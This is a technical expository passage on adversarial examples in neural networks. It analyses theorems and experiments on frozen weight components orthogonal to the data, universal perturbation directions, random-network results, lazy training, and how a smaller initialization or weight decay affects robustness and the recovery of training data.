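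The proof covers more than the single fixed x₀ in the theorem. Its random quantities are the lengths of the frozen components, their overlaps and the length of s, none of which involves x₀, the training labels or the number of training steps. If the starting weights satisfy the required bounds, the conclusion therefore holds for every input in P with k_opp ≥ 1, at every stage of training. Theorem 4.1 required x₀ to be chosen without knowledge of the frozen components. Here x₀ can be chosen with that knowledge, and a search of P for an exceptionally robust point can succeed only by finding one with a large output or few active opposing neurons.

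It also follows that someone who knows the starting weights and the subspace P can compute the direction s before training begins, without seeing any labels. They don't need to know k_opp, because they can lengthen the perturbation until the answer changes. Under the theorem's conditions, lengthening it never moves the output back toward the original answer, since no supporting neuron's input rises and no opposing neuron's input falls.

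This universality is somewhat looser than the usual kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016) defined a universal perturbation as one fixed vector that changes the label of most images. They computed such vectors for six deep networks trained on ImageNet. A vector of length 2,000, about 4% of an average image's length, changed the predicted label of 82 to 90% of the validation images. In another experiment, they fixed only the direction and adapted the length to each image, which is closer to Theorem 5.1.

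With two labels, a fixed vector along −s cannot change the network's answer on both classes. If it is long enough, it turns the answer +1 into −1, but it pushes inputs already labelled −1 further from the boundary, so the network outputs −1 for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar with 1,000 classes, where their perturbations mostly moved images into a few dominant labels.

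However, their perturbations also worked on networks they weren't computed for. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed the answers of each of the five other networks on at least 53% of images.

Theorem 5.1 cannot explain such transfer. Its direction s comes from one network's random starting weights, so a second network with independently drawn weights has an independent s. With 752 orthogonal dimensions, the angle between the two directions is typically within about 2° of a right angle. For clustered data, *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) derives a universal perturbation that does transfer, because it depends only on the data distribution.

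### The numbers at realistic image sizes

For 784-pixel images with a 32-dimensional data subspace, the width condition allows at most three neurons. Three neurons require ℓ ≥ 567 and four require ℓ ≥ 906, but ℓ is only 752. The table repeats the calculation for larger images, using the input sizes that *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives for CIFAR (3,072) and ImageNet (150,528). It assumes a 32-dimensional data subspace throughout, an output of 1, and k_opp = m/4, the expected share before training.

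| Input size d | Largest width allowed | Guaranteed probability | Bound on perturbation length | Typical input length √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3 | 0.82 | 46 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 8 | 0.91 | 45 | 55 |
| 150,528 | 209 | 0.99 | 45 | 388 |

In the first row, the guaranteed perturbation is longer than the image, so it is not small. The one-quarter share is only illustrative in that row, because three neurons cannot be split into quarters. With three neurons, k_opp is 1 or 2 wherever the theorem applies, and the bound is 35 or 17. At ImageNet size, the bound is about 12% of the input's length, but 209 neurons is a narrow layer for 150,528 inputs. A network of width 100 would need about 64,000 orthogonal directions.

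The condition also excludes the networks that Melamed and colleagues used for their illustrations, which had widths of 100 or more in two or three dimensions. With fewer than about 220 input dimensions, the condition excludes even a network with two neurons.

The guaranteed probability of 0.82 is lower than it needs to be. Almost all of the failure probability allowed by the bound comes from the term 5/√d, which covers unusually large overlaps. The proof adds the failure probabilities for positive and negative neurons as if each group had m members, although the two groups have m in total. Counting each neuron once raises the guarantee at d = 784 to about 0.93.

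The length bound is much more pessimistic. If a fraction a of the neurons is active, the initial slope along s is about a·√(ℓ/d), or 0.49 when half are active. At that slope, a perturbation of length 2 would bring an output of 1 to zero, compared with the proved bound of 46. The proof loses this factor of about 23 in four places:

- It ignores the falling contributions of the supporting neurons (a factor of 2).
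- It takes the output to −N(x₀) instead of zero (2).
- It guarantees only a quarter of the typical rise in each opposing neuron's input (4).
- It allows s to be longer than it typically is (√2).

The estimate of 2 assumes that the slope stays roughly constant, so it is not a proof. Experiments do suggest that short perturbations can change the network's answer. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial example a few units away. But their attack could also change the input within the data subspace, so the result does not measure the orthogonal distance.

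### Which conditions are essential?

Corollary 5.1 shows that if ℓ is at least a fixed fraction of d and k_opp is at least a fixed fraction of m, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times |N(x₀)|, with the same probability as before. The width condition still applies. For examples on the margin, whose outputs are at most about log²d by the argument of Remark 3.1, the perturbation is much shorter than an input of length √d when d is large enough. But with the proved constants, k_opp = m/4 and an output of log²d, the bound drops below the input's length only at about 300 million dimensions.

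Melamed and colleagues call the width condition, but not the other two requirements, a technical limitation of their proof. The dependence on the output arises because they assume only that the training data lie in a subspace, so a point far from the margin may have a very large output. Some opposing neurons must also be able to contribute to the output, because a network whose output weights all have the same sign cannot change the sign of its output.

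There is good reason to think the width condition is unnecessary. Daniely and Schacham needed a similar condition for random networks, with each layer much narrower than the one before, and conjectured that it was unnecessary. Bubeck and colleagues then proved a version of the result for two-layer random networks wider than the input dimension. Their proof uses the randomness of the whole weight vectors, so it does not carry over directly to trained networks.

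With ℓ = 752 and 100 neurons, far more than the permitted three, the typical sizes of the own term and the overlap imply that only about 0.3% of the neurons would move the wrong way along s. With 1,000 neurons, about a fifth would, and the proof fails because it needs every neuron to move the right way. But the initial slope of the output along s depends on the fraction of neurons that are active, not their number, so it is just as steep for 1,000 neurons as for 100.

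## How does this compare with untrained networks, and is the network nearly linear in these directions?

Between 2020 and 2022, several papers proved that untrained networks, whose weights are all still random, almost always have adversarial examples very close to any given input. Part of their argument also applies to the frozen components of a trained network.

### Networks with random weights

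For a linear function w·x whose weight vector w points in a random direction, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly orthogonal to x, so this distance is typically about ‖x‖/√d, or 1 for a 784-pixel image with ‖x‖ = 28. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a much shorter perturbation would usually fail even for this function. A length of order ‖x‖/√d is therefore essentially the shortest that a theorem about random networks can guarantee.

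The same holds for a random two-layer ReLU network. At an input of length √d, about half the neurons are active, so the gradient has length about √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. The output is a sum of many terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is also about 0.71. Dividing the output by the gradient's length gives a distance below 1 for about two thirds of networks, whatever the width and the input dimension. Bubeck and colleagues simulated 100 random networks with 100 inputs for each, and found that the gradient's length and the size of the step that changed the answer both stayed roughly constant as the width and the dimension grew.

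The calculation assumes that the slope persists until the output reaches zero. Daniely and Schacham justified this assumption for networks of any constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to few can produce every small output vector, even after losing a constant fraction of its columns. So the gradient cannot become small anywhere in a ball around x as long as enough neurons stay active in each layer. Following the gradient downhill then brings the output to zero along a path of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

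Bubeck and colleagues showed instead that the gradient barely changes near x, so a single gradient step is enough. For ReLU, they needed a width of at least about d·log²d and at most about e^(d^0.24), which left a gap at widths close to d. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, closed the gap and extended the result to any constant depth. Their only condition on width is that the narrowest layer be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width usually has almost the same output for all inputs of a given length, so perturbations that preserve the length don't change its predicted class.

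Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in a whole ball around x.

More recently, Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth have nearby adversarial examples, again with no upper limit on width. The argument is simplest for activations with φ(−z) = −φ(z). Rotating the input then has the same effect as drawing a new random first layer, and each label applies to half of all rotated copies of the input. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to some rotation in any given half, so a slight rotation is usually enough to change the label. The argument proves that the perturbation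 exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step of constant length finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%. Their theorem requires smooth activations, constant depth and layers that do not widen too quickly. Both results for convolutional networks of this general kind assume that the number of channels, even in the input, grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph has three channels whatever its resolution.

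### What survives training

These proofs rely on the weights being independent of x, which is no longer true after training. The output at a training point can grow far beyond 0.71, and the fraction of active neurons can move away from one half. Many neurons may also have inputs close to zero at x, so that a tiny step switches them all on or off. Bubeck and colleagues ruled this out for random ReLU networks, where the inputs w_i·x are normally distributed and few of them are close to zero. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

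One step of the argument still holds. Montanari and Wu split each weight vector into its component along x and the rest. The component along x determines whether the neuron is active at x and how much it contributes to the output. The rest is independent of both, so given which neurons are active, the gradient in the d − 1 directions orthogonal to x is still normally distributed.

Replacing the line through x with the data subspace P gives the argument behind Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues. The randomness then covers ℓ directions instead of d − 1, which multiplies the typical gradient's length by about √(ℓ/d). More seriously, this step neither limits the output nor guarantees that half the neurons are active.

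For convolutional networks, even this step usually fails, because their filters rarely have frozen components.

### Lazy training

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each weight changes only slightly. In this regime, called lazy training, the network is nearly linear in its weights, although it can still be nonlinear in its input.

When training moves the weights only a little, much of the random network remains. Suppose a bias-free two-layer network trains on one 784-pixel image of length 28 until its output on that image has risen by 1. The output equals the dot product of the gradient and the input, so the gradient needs to change by only 1/28 ≈ 0.04, compared with its initial length of 0.71. With many training examples the changes add up, so this calculation doesn't establish what happens in general.

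Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable to a single-gradient-step attack, even when they are guaranteed to predict well on new data. Similarly, *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) reports that a trained network inherits the non-robustness of a large random initialization. The frozen components are a more extreme case of this inheritance and do not require lazy training.

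More recent theory shows that lazy training need not produce a fragile network. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) studied networks trained to predict a number from noisy examples. They worked in the limit of very large width, where a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes training. They measured the largest squared error an adversary can cause by moving a test input up to a distance r, averaged over test inputs. If training stops at the right time, this error shrinks with the number of examples n as fast as any method can achieve for target functions of the same smoothness.

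If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the error grows at least in proportion to log(n·r^d), provided n·r^d tends to infinity. This is because a ball of radius r then contains many training points, roughly in proportion to n·r^d, and the adversary can move the input to the one with the largest label error. In a simulation with ten noisy points on a line, a network with 100,000 hidden neurons developed sharp peaks at the training points.

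This weakness is different from the one in the orthogonal directions. The data of Hou and colleagues fill a cube, so no direction is orthogonal to them. Their networks also start as two identical halves whose outputs cancel for every input. In a two-layer network, the same pairing would remove most of the orthogonal gradient. The two neurons in a pair have equal frozen components and opposite output weights, so their contributions to this gradient cancel when both are active, and in lazy training one rarely switches on or off without the other. The favourable result for early stopping therefore does not contradict the 2022 results on networks that start from a large random function.

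### How much the orthogonal gradient changes

Outside the lazy regime, the slope could still change before a perturbation reaches the decision boundary. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, contains theorems on how much the slope can change in the orthogonal directions.

They took their definition of near-linearity from Bubeck and colleagues, who distinguished three scales. Over microscopic distances no neuron switches, and a ReLU network is exactly linear. Over macroscopic distances, comparable to √d, it can be very complicated. Adversarial perturbations belong to the mesoscopic scale in between. A network is nearly linear there if, for every perturbation v much shorter than √d,

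‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + v)‖ is much smaller than ‖∇N(x₀)‖.

"Much shorter" and "much smaller" mean that the ratios tend to zero as d grows. The theorems concern only perturbations orthogonal to P and the orthogonal part of the gradient. Within P, the network can be as nonlinear as fitting the labels requires.

The theorems also replace ReLU with a smooth, leaky activation φ. Its slope must be at least some b > 0 everywhere, and must change by at most κ per unit of input. One example is

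φ(z) = 0.1z + 0.9·log(1 + e^z),

whose slope rises smoothly from 0.1 to 1, so that b = 0.1 and κ = 0.225.

Smoothness is needed because training on arbitrary data could leave many ReLU neurons right at their switching points. The leak ensures that every neuron contributes to the gradient. Without it, all the neurons could be inactive at x₀, and the gradient would be zero.

The paper uses ℓ for the dimension of P. With ℓ as the number of orthogonal directions instead, its upper bound is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every orthogonal perturbation of length at most R changes the orthogonal gradient by at most

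20κR·(√(log(m/δ)/ℓ) + log(1/δ)/m).

The proof adapts the one for random networks. A perturbation v changes the input of neuron i by h_i·v, which is typically only about R/√d because h_i is random. The neuron's slope changes by at most κ times this amount. The resulting changes to the gradient have random signs and largely cancel. To cover all perturbations at once, the proof bounds the gradient change at each point of a fine grid and then bounds the difference between grid points, which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

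The proof does not establish two details of the statement. The grid does not range over x₀, so the argument supports the bound only for a point chosen without knowledge of the frozen components, not for all points of P at once. One term in the proof shrinks only like 1/√m, as in the version by Bubeck and colleagues, so the 1/m in the bound is probably a mistake.

The lower bound on the gradient follows from the conditioning argument. The orthogonal gradient is the sum of u_i φ′(w_i·x₀) h_i over all the neurons. Given the course of training, it is normally distributed with variance at least b²/d in each of ℓ directions. Its length is therefore at least

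b·√(ℓ/d)·√(1 − 2√(log(1/δ)/ℓ)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The published bound lacks the factor √(ℓ/d) and has d instead of ℓ under the inner root. Its proof treats the frozen components as if they had d random coordinates, but they have only ℓ. The missing factor is 0.98 for ℓ = 752 and d = 784, and one half if only a quarter of the directions are orthogonal. (The proof also takes b outside a sum of vectors, which is not valid in general, but conditioning on the training avoids that step.)

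Together, the bounds imply that the network is nearly linear in the orthogonal directions. Corollary 4.3 of the paper assumes that b is fixed, that ℓ is at least a fixed fraction of d, that the width is at least proportional to ℓ, and that R is much smaller than √ℓ. Under these assumptions, the missing factor does not affect this conclusion. But the upper bound also contains a logarithm of the width, so R must be smaller than √ℓ by a further logarithmic factor.

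A large orthogonal gradient at x₀ does not by itself guarantee that a small step changes the sign of the output, because the gradient could change along the way. If the gradient has length g at x₀ and changes by at most g/2 along the step, then moving slightly more than 2|N(x₀)|/g along it, in the direction that brings the output towards zero, is enough to change the sign. For large d, this argument covers wide networks with smooth, leaky activations and moderate outputs. Theorem 5.1 covers ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than orthogonal directions. Neither result covers wide ReLU networks trained on arbitrary data in P.

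The constants are again too large for the bounds to be useful for small images. With the example activation, d = 784, ℓ = 752, 1,000 neurons and δ = 1%, the upper bound allows a perturbation of length 1 to change the gradient by up to 0.58, while the lower bound guarantees a gradient of only 0.09. If the width equals ℓ, the upper bound for such a perturbation falls below the guaranteed gradient only when there are about 30,000 orthogonal directions. Typical changes are much smaller than the upper bound. If the neurons' inputs were spread out as they were before training, a fixed perturbation of length 1 would change the 784-pixel network's gradient by about 0.007, or 1% of its typical length.

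### Measurements on image classifiers

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir also measured how the gradient changes in two deep networks built to resist attacks, one for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one for ImageNet. They moved from each test image in 100 equal steps, either in a random direction or along the gradient. In total, the steps changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

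The gradient hardly changed in random directions. Each step along the gradient changed it very little, but the changes added up, and the total varied considerably between images. The average total was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. The paper takes this lack of growth with dimension as a sign that the networks are nearly linear in adversarial directions too.

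That is weak evidence for the limit in the definition, which requires the relative change to shrink as d grows. With a fixed bound on the change to each pixel, the perturbation's length can grow in proportion to √d. The random moves were about 1.7 long for CIFAR-100 and 6.1 for ImageNet, or 3.1% and 1.6% of √d. If the relative change were proportional to this percentage, it would have been about half as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, but the two networks also differed in architecture and training.

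A second experiment compared the networks' outputs with a linear approximation as the input moved toward an adversarial example. The two agreed closely for the images shown. Neither experiment separated directions orthogonal to the data from other directions. Bartlett and colleagues note that some robust training methods try to remove near-linearity and others preserve it, so robust training may also affect the result.

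## Do a smaller initialization and weight decay remove the sensitivity?

Both remedies shrink the frozen components, and the sensitivity shrinks in the same proportion. A smaller initialization starts these components closer to zero, and weight decay pulls them towards zero at every step. Neither makes them exactly zero in a finite training run, but either can make the orthogonal perturbation needed to change the network's prediction longer than the input.

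### A smaller initialization

Theorem 6.1 of Melamed and colleagues allows any initialization scale β instead of the standard 1/√d. At a point x₀ in P where k of the m neurons are active, the orthogonal part g of the gradient satisfies

‖g‖ ≤ β√(2kℓ/m) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

The proof is nearly the same as for the lower bound in Theorem 4.1. The squared length of g is again a multiple, now kβ²/m, of a sum of ℓ squared standard normal variables. This time the sum must rarely be much larger than ℓ. Laurent and Massart's inequality states that the sum exceeds ℓ + 2√(ℓt) + 2t with probability at most e^(−t). With t = ℓ/16 this threshold is 1.625ℓ, which is below 2ℓ, and taking the square root gives the theorem. (The published proof cites the lemma for the lower tail at this step, but the correct lemma stands just before it in the appendix.)

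Theorem 4.1 also holds for any β, with a guaranteed gradient of at least β√(kℓ/(2m)), and the upper bound is only twice that. So if the fraction of active neurons stays the same, making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the orthogonal gradient about ten times smaller, whatever the training data.

Since k ≤ m and ℓ ≤ d, the upper bound on the gradient is never more than β√(2d). Corollary 6.1 sets β = 1/(d√2), which makes this 1/√d. For a 784-pixel image, β is then 0.0009, about 40 times smaller than the standard 0.036, and the gradient is at most 0.036. If the slope stayed constant, reducing an output of 1 to zero would take an orthogonal step of at least 28, which is the norm of the image. The required reduction in β is a factor of √(2d), which grows with the input dimension. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 inputs, it is about 550.

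A smaller gradient helps only if the output doesn't shrink in proportion. Training keeps it from doing so, as the two-neuron network on the line y = x illustrates. Dividing all its starting weights by 10 makes the frozen components (0.06, −0.06) and (−0.05, 0.05). After the same gradient step as before, the output at (1, 1) rises to 0.24, compared with 0.4 from the larger start. A step towards the upper left must now be 3.64 long to reach the decision boundary, which is ten times as long as before and more than twice the length of the input. The starting output was zero in both cases and both neurons were active, so the gradient step added the same amounts to the weights along the line, while the components across the line stayed ten times smaller.

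### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½λ‖w_i‖² for each neuron to the loss. The gradient of this penalty with respect to w_i is λw_i, and its orthogonal part is λh_i. The rest of the gradient lies in P, as before, so a step of size η gives

new h_i = h_i − ηλh_i = (1 − ηλ)h_i.

After T steps, every frozen component is its starting value multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T. Apart from this common factor it is still independent of everything that happens in P, and the previous proof applies with β = (1 − ηλ)^T/√d. The result is Theorem 6.2:

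‖g‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^T · √(2kℓ/(md)), again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

Corollary 6.2 requires enough steps to bring (1 − ηλ)^T down to 1/√(2d), which again limits the gradient to 1/√d. For d = 784 this takes about 3.7/(ηλ) steps, or 37,000 when ηλ = 0.0001. With batches of 100 drawn from the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that is about 61 passes through the data. The dimension matters much less here than for the initialization, because the number of steps grows only logarithmically with d. At ImageNet size it is 6.3/(ηλ). If the step size changes during training, (1 − ηλ)^T is replaced by the product of 1 − ηλ over all steps, so late steps with a tiny η contribute little.

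Melamed and colleagues describe weight decay as equivalent to starting from smaller weights and training without a penalty, which is true only in the orthogonal directions. Within P the penalty keeps opposing the gradient of the loss, so the two remedies can produce different networks there. The initialization scale can still matter within P when weight decay is used. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) describes networks with 100 neurons and five inputs, trained with λ = 0.00001. From a small initialization, the effective rank of the first-layer weights (a continuous measure of how many independent directions they use) fell within 1,000 epochs and stayed low, but a small initialization could also lead to larger weights overall.

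Since the penalty applies to all the first-layer weights, one might expect it to shrink the output as much as the gradient, so that the distance to the boundary stayed the same. A network trained on a single image shows why it doesn't. Let the image have length 28 and label +1, and suppose training continues until the penalized loss stops changing. The penalty then exactly balances the loss for each neuron. For an active neuron this means

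λw_i = u_i x/(1 + e^q),

where q is the output on the image. A neuron with a negative output weight cannot satisfy this while active, because its weight vector would point away from x. About a quarter of the neurons start out active with a positive output weight, and adding up their contributions gives

q(1 + e^q) = 784/(4λ).

The solution is q ≈ 8.4 for λ = 0.005 and still 3.9 for λ = 1. The loss keeps the output confident within P, but nothing opposes weight decay in the orthogonal directions, so the weights there keep shrinking towards zero.

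### The shortest possible perturbation

Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 bound the gradient only at points of P. After an orthogonal step, the set of active neurons now depends on the frozen components. Neurons whose frozen components point along the step are more likely to be active, and their contributions to the slope may add up instead of cancelling. A small gradient at x₀ therefore doesn't rule out a steep slope a short distance away.

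The following derivation closes this gap. It is not in the 2023 paper, and it needs only a basic property of the ReLU and a standard bound for random matrices. Let z be orthogonal to P. Adding z to x₀ changes the input of neuron i by h_i·z. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers farther apart, so the neuron's contribution to the output changes by at most |h_i·z|/√m. Summing over the neurons and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

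|N(x₀ + z) − N(x₀)| ≤ (1/√m) Σ |h_i·z| ≤ √(Σ (h_i·z)²) = ‖Ŵz‖,

where Ŵ is the matrix whose rows are the frozen components. In coordinates for the orthogonal directions, Ŵ has m rows and ℓ columns of independent normal entries with standard deviation β. Such a matrix stretches no vector by more than β(√m + √ℓ + t), except with probability at most e^(−t²/2). To change the sign of the output, a perturbation must change it by at least |N(x₀)|. Its length is therefore at least

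|N(x₀)| / (β(√m + √ℓ + t)).

With t = 3, the bound fails with a probability of about 1% at most, and for large matrices t has little effect on the bound. Ŵ does not depend on x₀ or the labels, so the bound holds for all points of P at once, at every stage of training. With weight decay, β is again (1 − ηλ)^T/√d.

The table applies these formulas to a 784-pixel image of length 28 and a 32-dimensional data subspace. The network has width 100, with half its neurons active and an output of 1. The last column uses t = 0.

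| Frozen components divided by | Weight-decay steps needed (ηλ = 0.0001) | Upper bound on the gradient at x₀ | Lower bound on the perturbation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 0.098 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 37,000 | 0.024 | 30 |

In the last row, even the best orthogonal attack needs a perturbation longer than the image.

The derivation also indicates how good Theorem 5.1 is. At the standard scale β = 1/√d, with m ≤ ℓ, the lower bound (for t = 0) is at least

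½ · |N(x₀)| · √(d/ℓ).

The perturbation in Theorem 5.1 has length at most 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k_opp) · √(d/ℓ). *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* restates this rate as |N(x₀)|·√(d/ℓ), up to constants, and the lower bound has the same form. If the number of active opposing neurons, k_opp, is a fixed fraction of the width m, no other orthogonal perturbation is shorter by more than a constant factor. For k_opp = m/4, that factor is at most about 90.

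The proof of Theorem 5.1 also works for other initialization scales, with the perturbation's length and the lower bound both proportional to 1/β. With either a smaller initialization or weight decay, the universal direction s still exists and a step along it still changes the network's answer, but the step must be longer by the same factor by which the frozen components shrank.

For wide networks, the lower bound is probably too pessimistic. At the standard scale and with an output of 1, the bound falls to 0.47 for 1,000 neurons and 0.22 for 10,000, although the slope at x₀ doesn't depend on the width. The derivation adds up absolute values, as if every neuron moved the output in the same direction, but about half of the output weights are positive and half are negative.

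If training also changes the output weights, the bound must be divided by the norm of the output weight vector, which starts at 1. The scale of the first layer means little on its own, because dividing the first-layer weights by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 gives a network that computes the same function.

### Tests of both remedies

Melamed and colleagues tested the two remedies on the network from their illustrations, which was trained on seven points on the line y = x. In one run they divided PyTorch's default initial weights by 3 in both layers, and in another they used an L2 penalty of 0.005. They stopped every run at the same output margin. With either remedy, the boundary was much farther from the data in the direction perpendicular to the line.

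Dividing the initial weights of both layers by 3 makes the starting slope across the line about 9 times smaller, so this run does not isolate the effect of the first layer's scale. The run with the penalty used a step size of 0.02, which gives ηλ = 0.0001 if the penalty has the form used in the theorem. At this rate, the frozen components take about 11,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 3.

Another experiment used 25 training points arranged in a grid on a plane in three-dimensional space. In one version, the plane passed through the origin, the network had 400 neurons, and training stopped at a margin of 0.1. Starting with weights a third of their default size, or using a weight penalty of 0.005, made the decision boundary almost perpendicular to the plane.

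For a second version, they chose settings that make the effect smaller and easier to see in a plot. The network had 4,000 neurons, with output weights initialized at ±1. The first-layer weights had a standard deviation of 0.58 in the ordinary run and 0.17 in the run with a small initialization, and a third run had a penalty of 0.8 on the first layer. Both remedies again moved the boundary away from the data, which agrees with the theory. But the theory doesn't cover this case, because the grid lay in the plane z = 0.5, which misses the origin, so the third coordinate of each weight vector is not frozen. Training changes it by half as much as it changes the neuron's bias, because the third input is always 0.5 and the bias acts like a weight on a constant input of 1.

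The third set of pictures shows a five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on the same seven points on a line. Dividing the starting weights by 3 in all five layers produced a boundary almost perpendicular to the line, and a penalty of 0.01 had a similar effect. This is encouraging for deeper networks, but dividing the weights in all five layers by 3 reduces the slope by a factor of up to 243, and the first layer contributes only a factor of 3.

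All these examples have only one direction perpendicular to the data, and the theorems guarantee very little in that case. A test in 784 dimensions is more informative. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks with standard initialization, except that they divided the first layer's starting weights by a factor that varied from run to run. One dataset was random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other was MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions by principal component analysis. After training, they picked 200 points at random and attacked each one by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the loss and then projects the perturbation back onto the permitted set.

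The experiments compared three attacks: one confined to the data subspace, one confined to the orthogonal directions, and one unrestricted. As the first layer's initialization shrank, the orthogonal and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations. The perturbation needed within the data subspace hardly changed, as the theory predicts, because the frozen components have no effect there.

The last result limits what a smaller initialization can achieve. An unrestricted attacker can always use a perturbation within P, so the distance to the boundary can never exceed the distance within P, where a trained network may still be vulnerable. The attack also may not find the shortest perturbation that changes the label, so the measured distances could be too large. Both datasets lay exactly in a subspace, and in later simulations with data only close to one, a smaller initialization and weight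 decay barely helped.

A small initialization can also slow training. When both layers are trained, the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights of the other, so small weights grow slowly at first. Melamed and colleagues used larger steps in most of these runs, for example 0.04 instead of 0.02 for the two-layer network on the line. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compares the two remedies on a regression problem with four training points. Networks with a large initialization reached a low training error within a few hundred updates, while those with a small one took longer. After 80,000 epochs, the network with a large initialization and weight decay looked much like the one with a small initialization. In both, most weight vectors fell into two groups of similar direction. The network with a large initialization and no weight decay never developed such groups.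 Weight decay gave a similar result to a small initialization without the slow start, but it took effect only long after the network had fitted the data.

### Bounds for networks of any depth

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) bounds the influence of the starting weights for networks of any depth and perturbations in any direction. It starts from the well-known fact that if no activation function has a slope above 1, a perturbation of length ε changes the output by at most ε times the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The inequality with Ŵ above is a special case of this bound, for two layers and orthogonal perturbations.

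They then bound how much these norms can grow in t steps of gradient descent. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in weight space, and the step size is at most 1/L. If a layer starts at W₀ and training converges to W*, Theorem 6 limits the change in the output to

ε times the product, over all layers, of (2^t‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1)‖W*‖).

A smaller starting norm gives a smaller bound, but the bound is still far too large to be useful. After 300 epochs, the length of training in the main experiments, 2^t is about 10⁹⁰. 2^t can be replaced by (1 + ηL)^t, which grows roughly linearly in t for small steps, but only while tηL is small.

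Ennadir and colleagues also take the bound's growth as a sign that longer training makes networks more vulnerable. An upper bound cannot show this, because the true sensitivity may stay far below it. For example, the first-layer weights do not grow in the orthogonal directions.

Their Lemma 7 is closer to Theorem 6.2. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. The factor in front of ‖W₀‖ then becomes (1 − μ/L)^t, so the influence of the starting weights decays to zero. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights, but weight decay makes it strongly convex in the frozen directions, where the penalized loss is ½λ‖h_i‖² and has its minimum at zero. With μ = λ and a step size of η = 1/L, the factor in the lemma equals the (1 − ηλ)^t of Theorem 6.2.

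Most of their experiments concern graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using the features of each node and its neighbours. They trained two-layer networks on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations, and attacked them by adding or deleting 10 to 40% of the links, repeating each experiment 10 times. The attacks succeeded more often as the variance of the starting weights grew, and with 30 or 40% of the links changed, the success rates differed by 5 to 15% between the settings. During training, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell, while accuracy on unchanged graphs levelled off.

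Ordinary networks trained on MNIST with four common initialization schemes had similar accuracy on unperturbed images. Under an attack with ε = 0.1, the accuracies of the best and worst schemes differed by about 60%. But the schemes differ in the shape of the initial weight distribution as well as its scale, and the attack could change any pixel. The frozen components, such as the weights for pixels that are black in every training image, may account for part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate their contribution.

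### Easier recovery of the training data

Both remedies can compromise the privacy of the training data. In 2022, Haim and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows only a classifier's trained weights can sometimes recover images it was trained on. Their method worked when the first layer started from extremely small weights, and failed with standard initialization. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues found that weight decay makes recovery possible with standard initialization too, and that for some values of λ the attack recovers considerably more images than with a small initialization.

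The attack uses the balance between the penalty and the loss. When training with weight decay has converged, the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, and every weight vector in the first layer satisfies

w_i = Σ c_ij x_j, with the sum running over the training inputs.

This is the formula from the freezing argument without the starting value. The attacker searches for images and coefficients that reproduce all the network's weights as closely as possible, using the gradients for the later layers as well. The only constraint is that the pixel values stay within the normal range.

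With standard initialization and no weight decay, the weight components orthogonal to the training data keep their random starting values. Buzaglo and colleagues trained on at most 500 small colour photographs in most of their experiments, and these span at most 500 of the 3,072 input dimensions. At least 2,572 directions are then orthogonal to the training set, so in a fully connected first layer, at least about 84% of the squared length of a typical starting weight vector stays frozen. No combination of training images can account for this part. Shrinking it makes the network more robust and also removes noise that obscures the training data.

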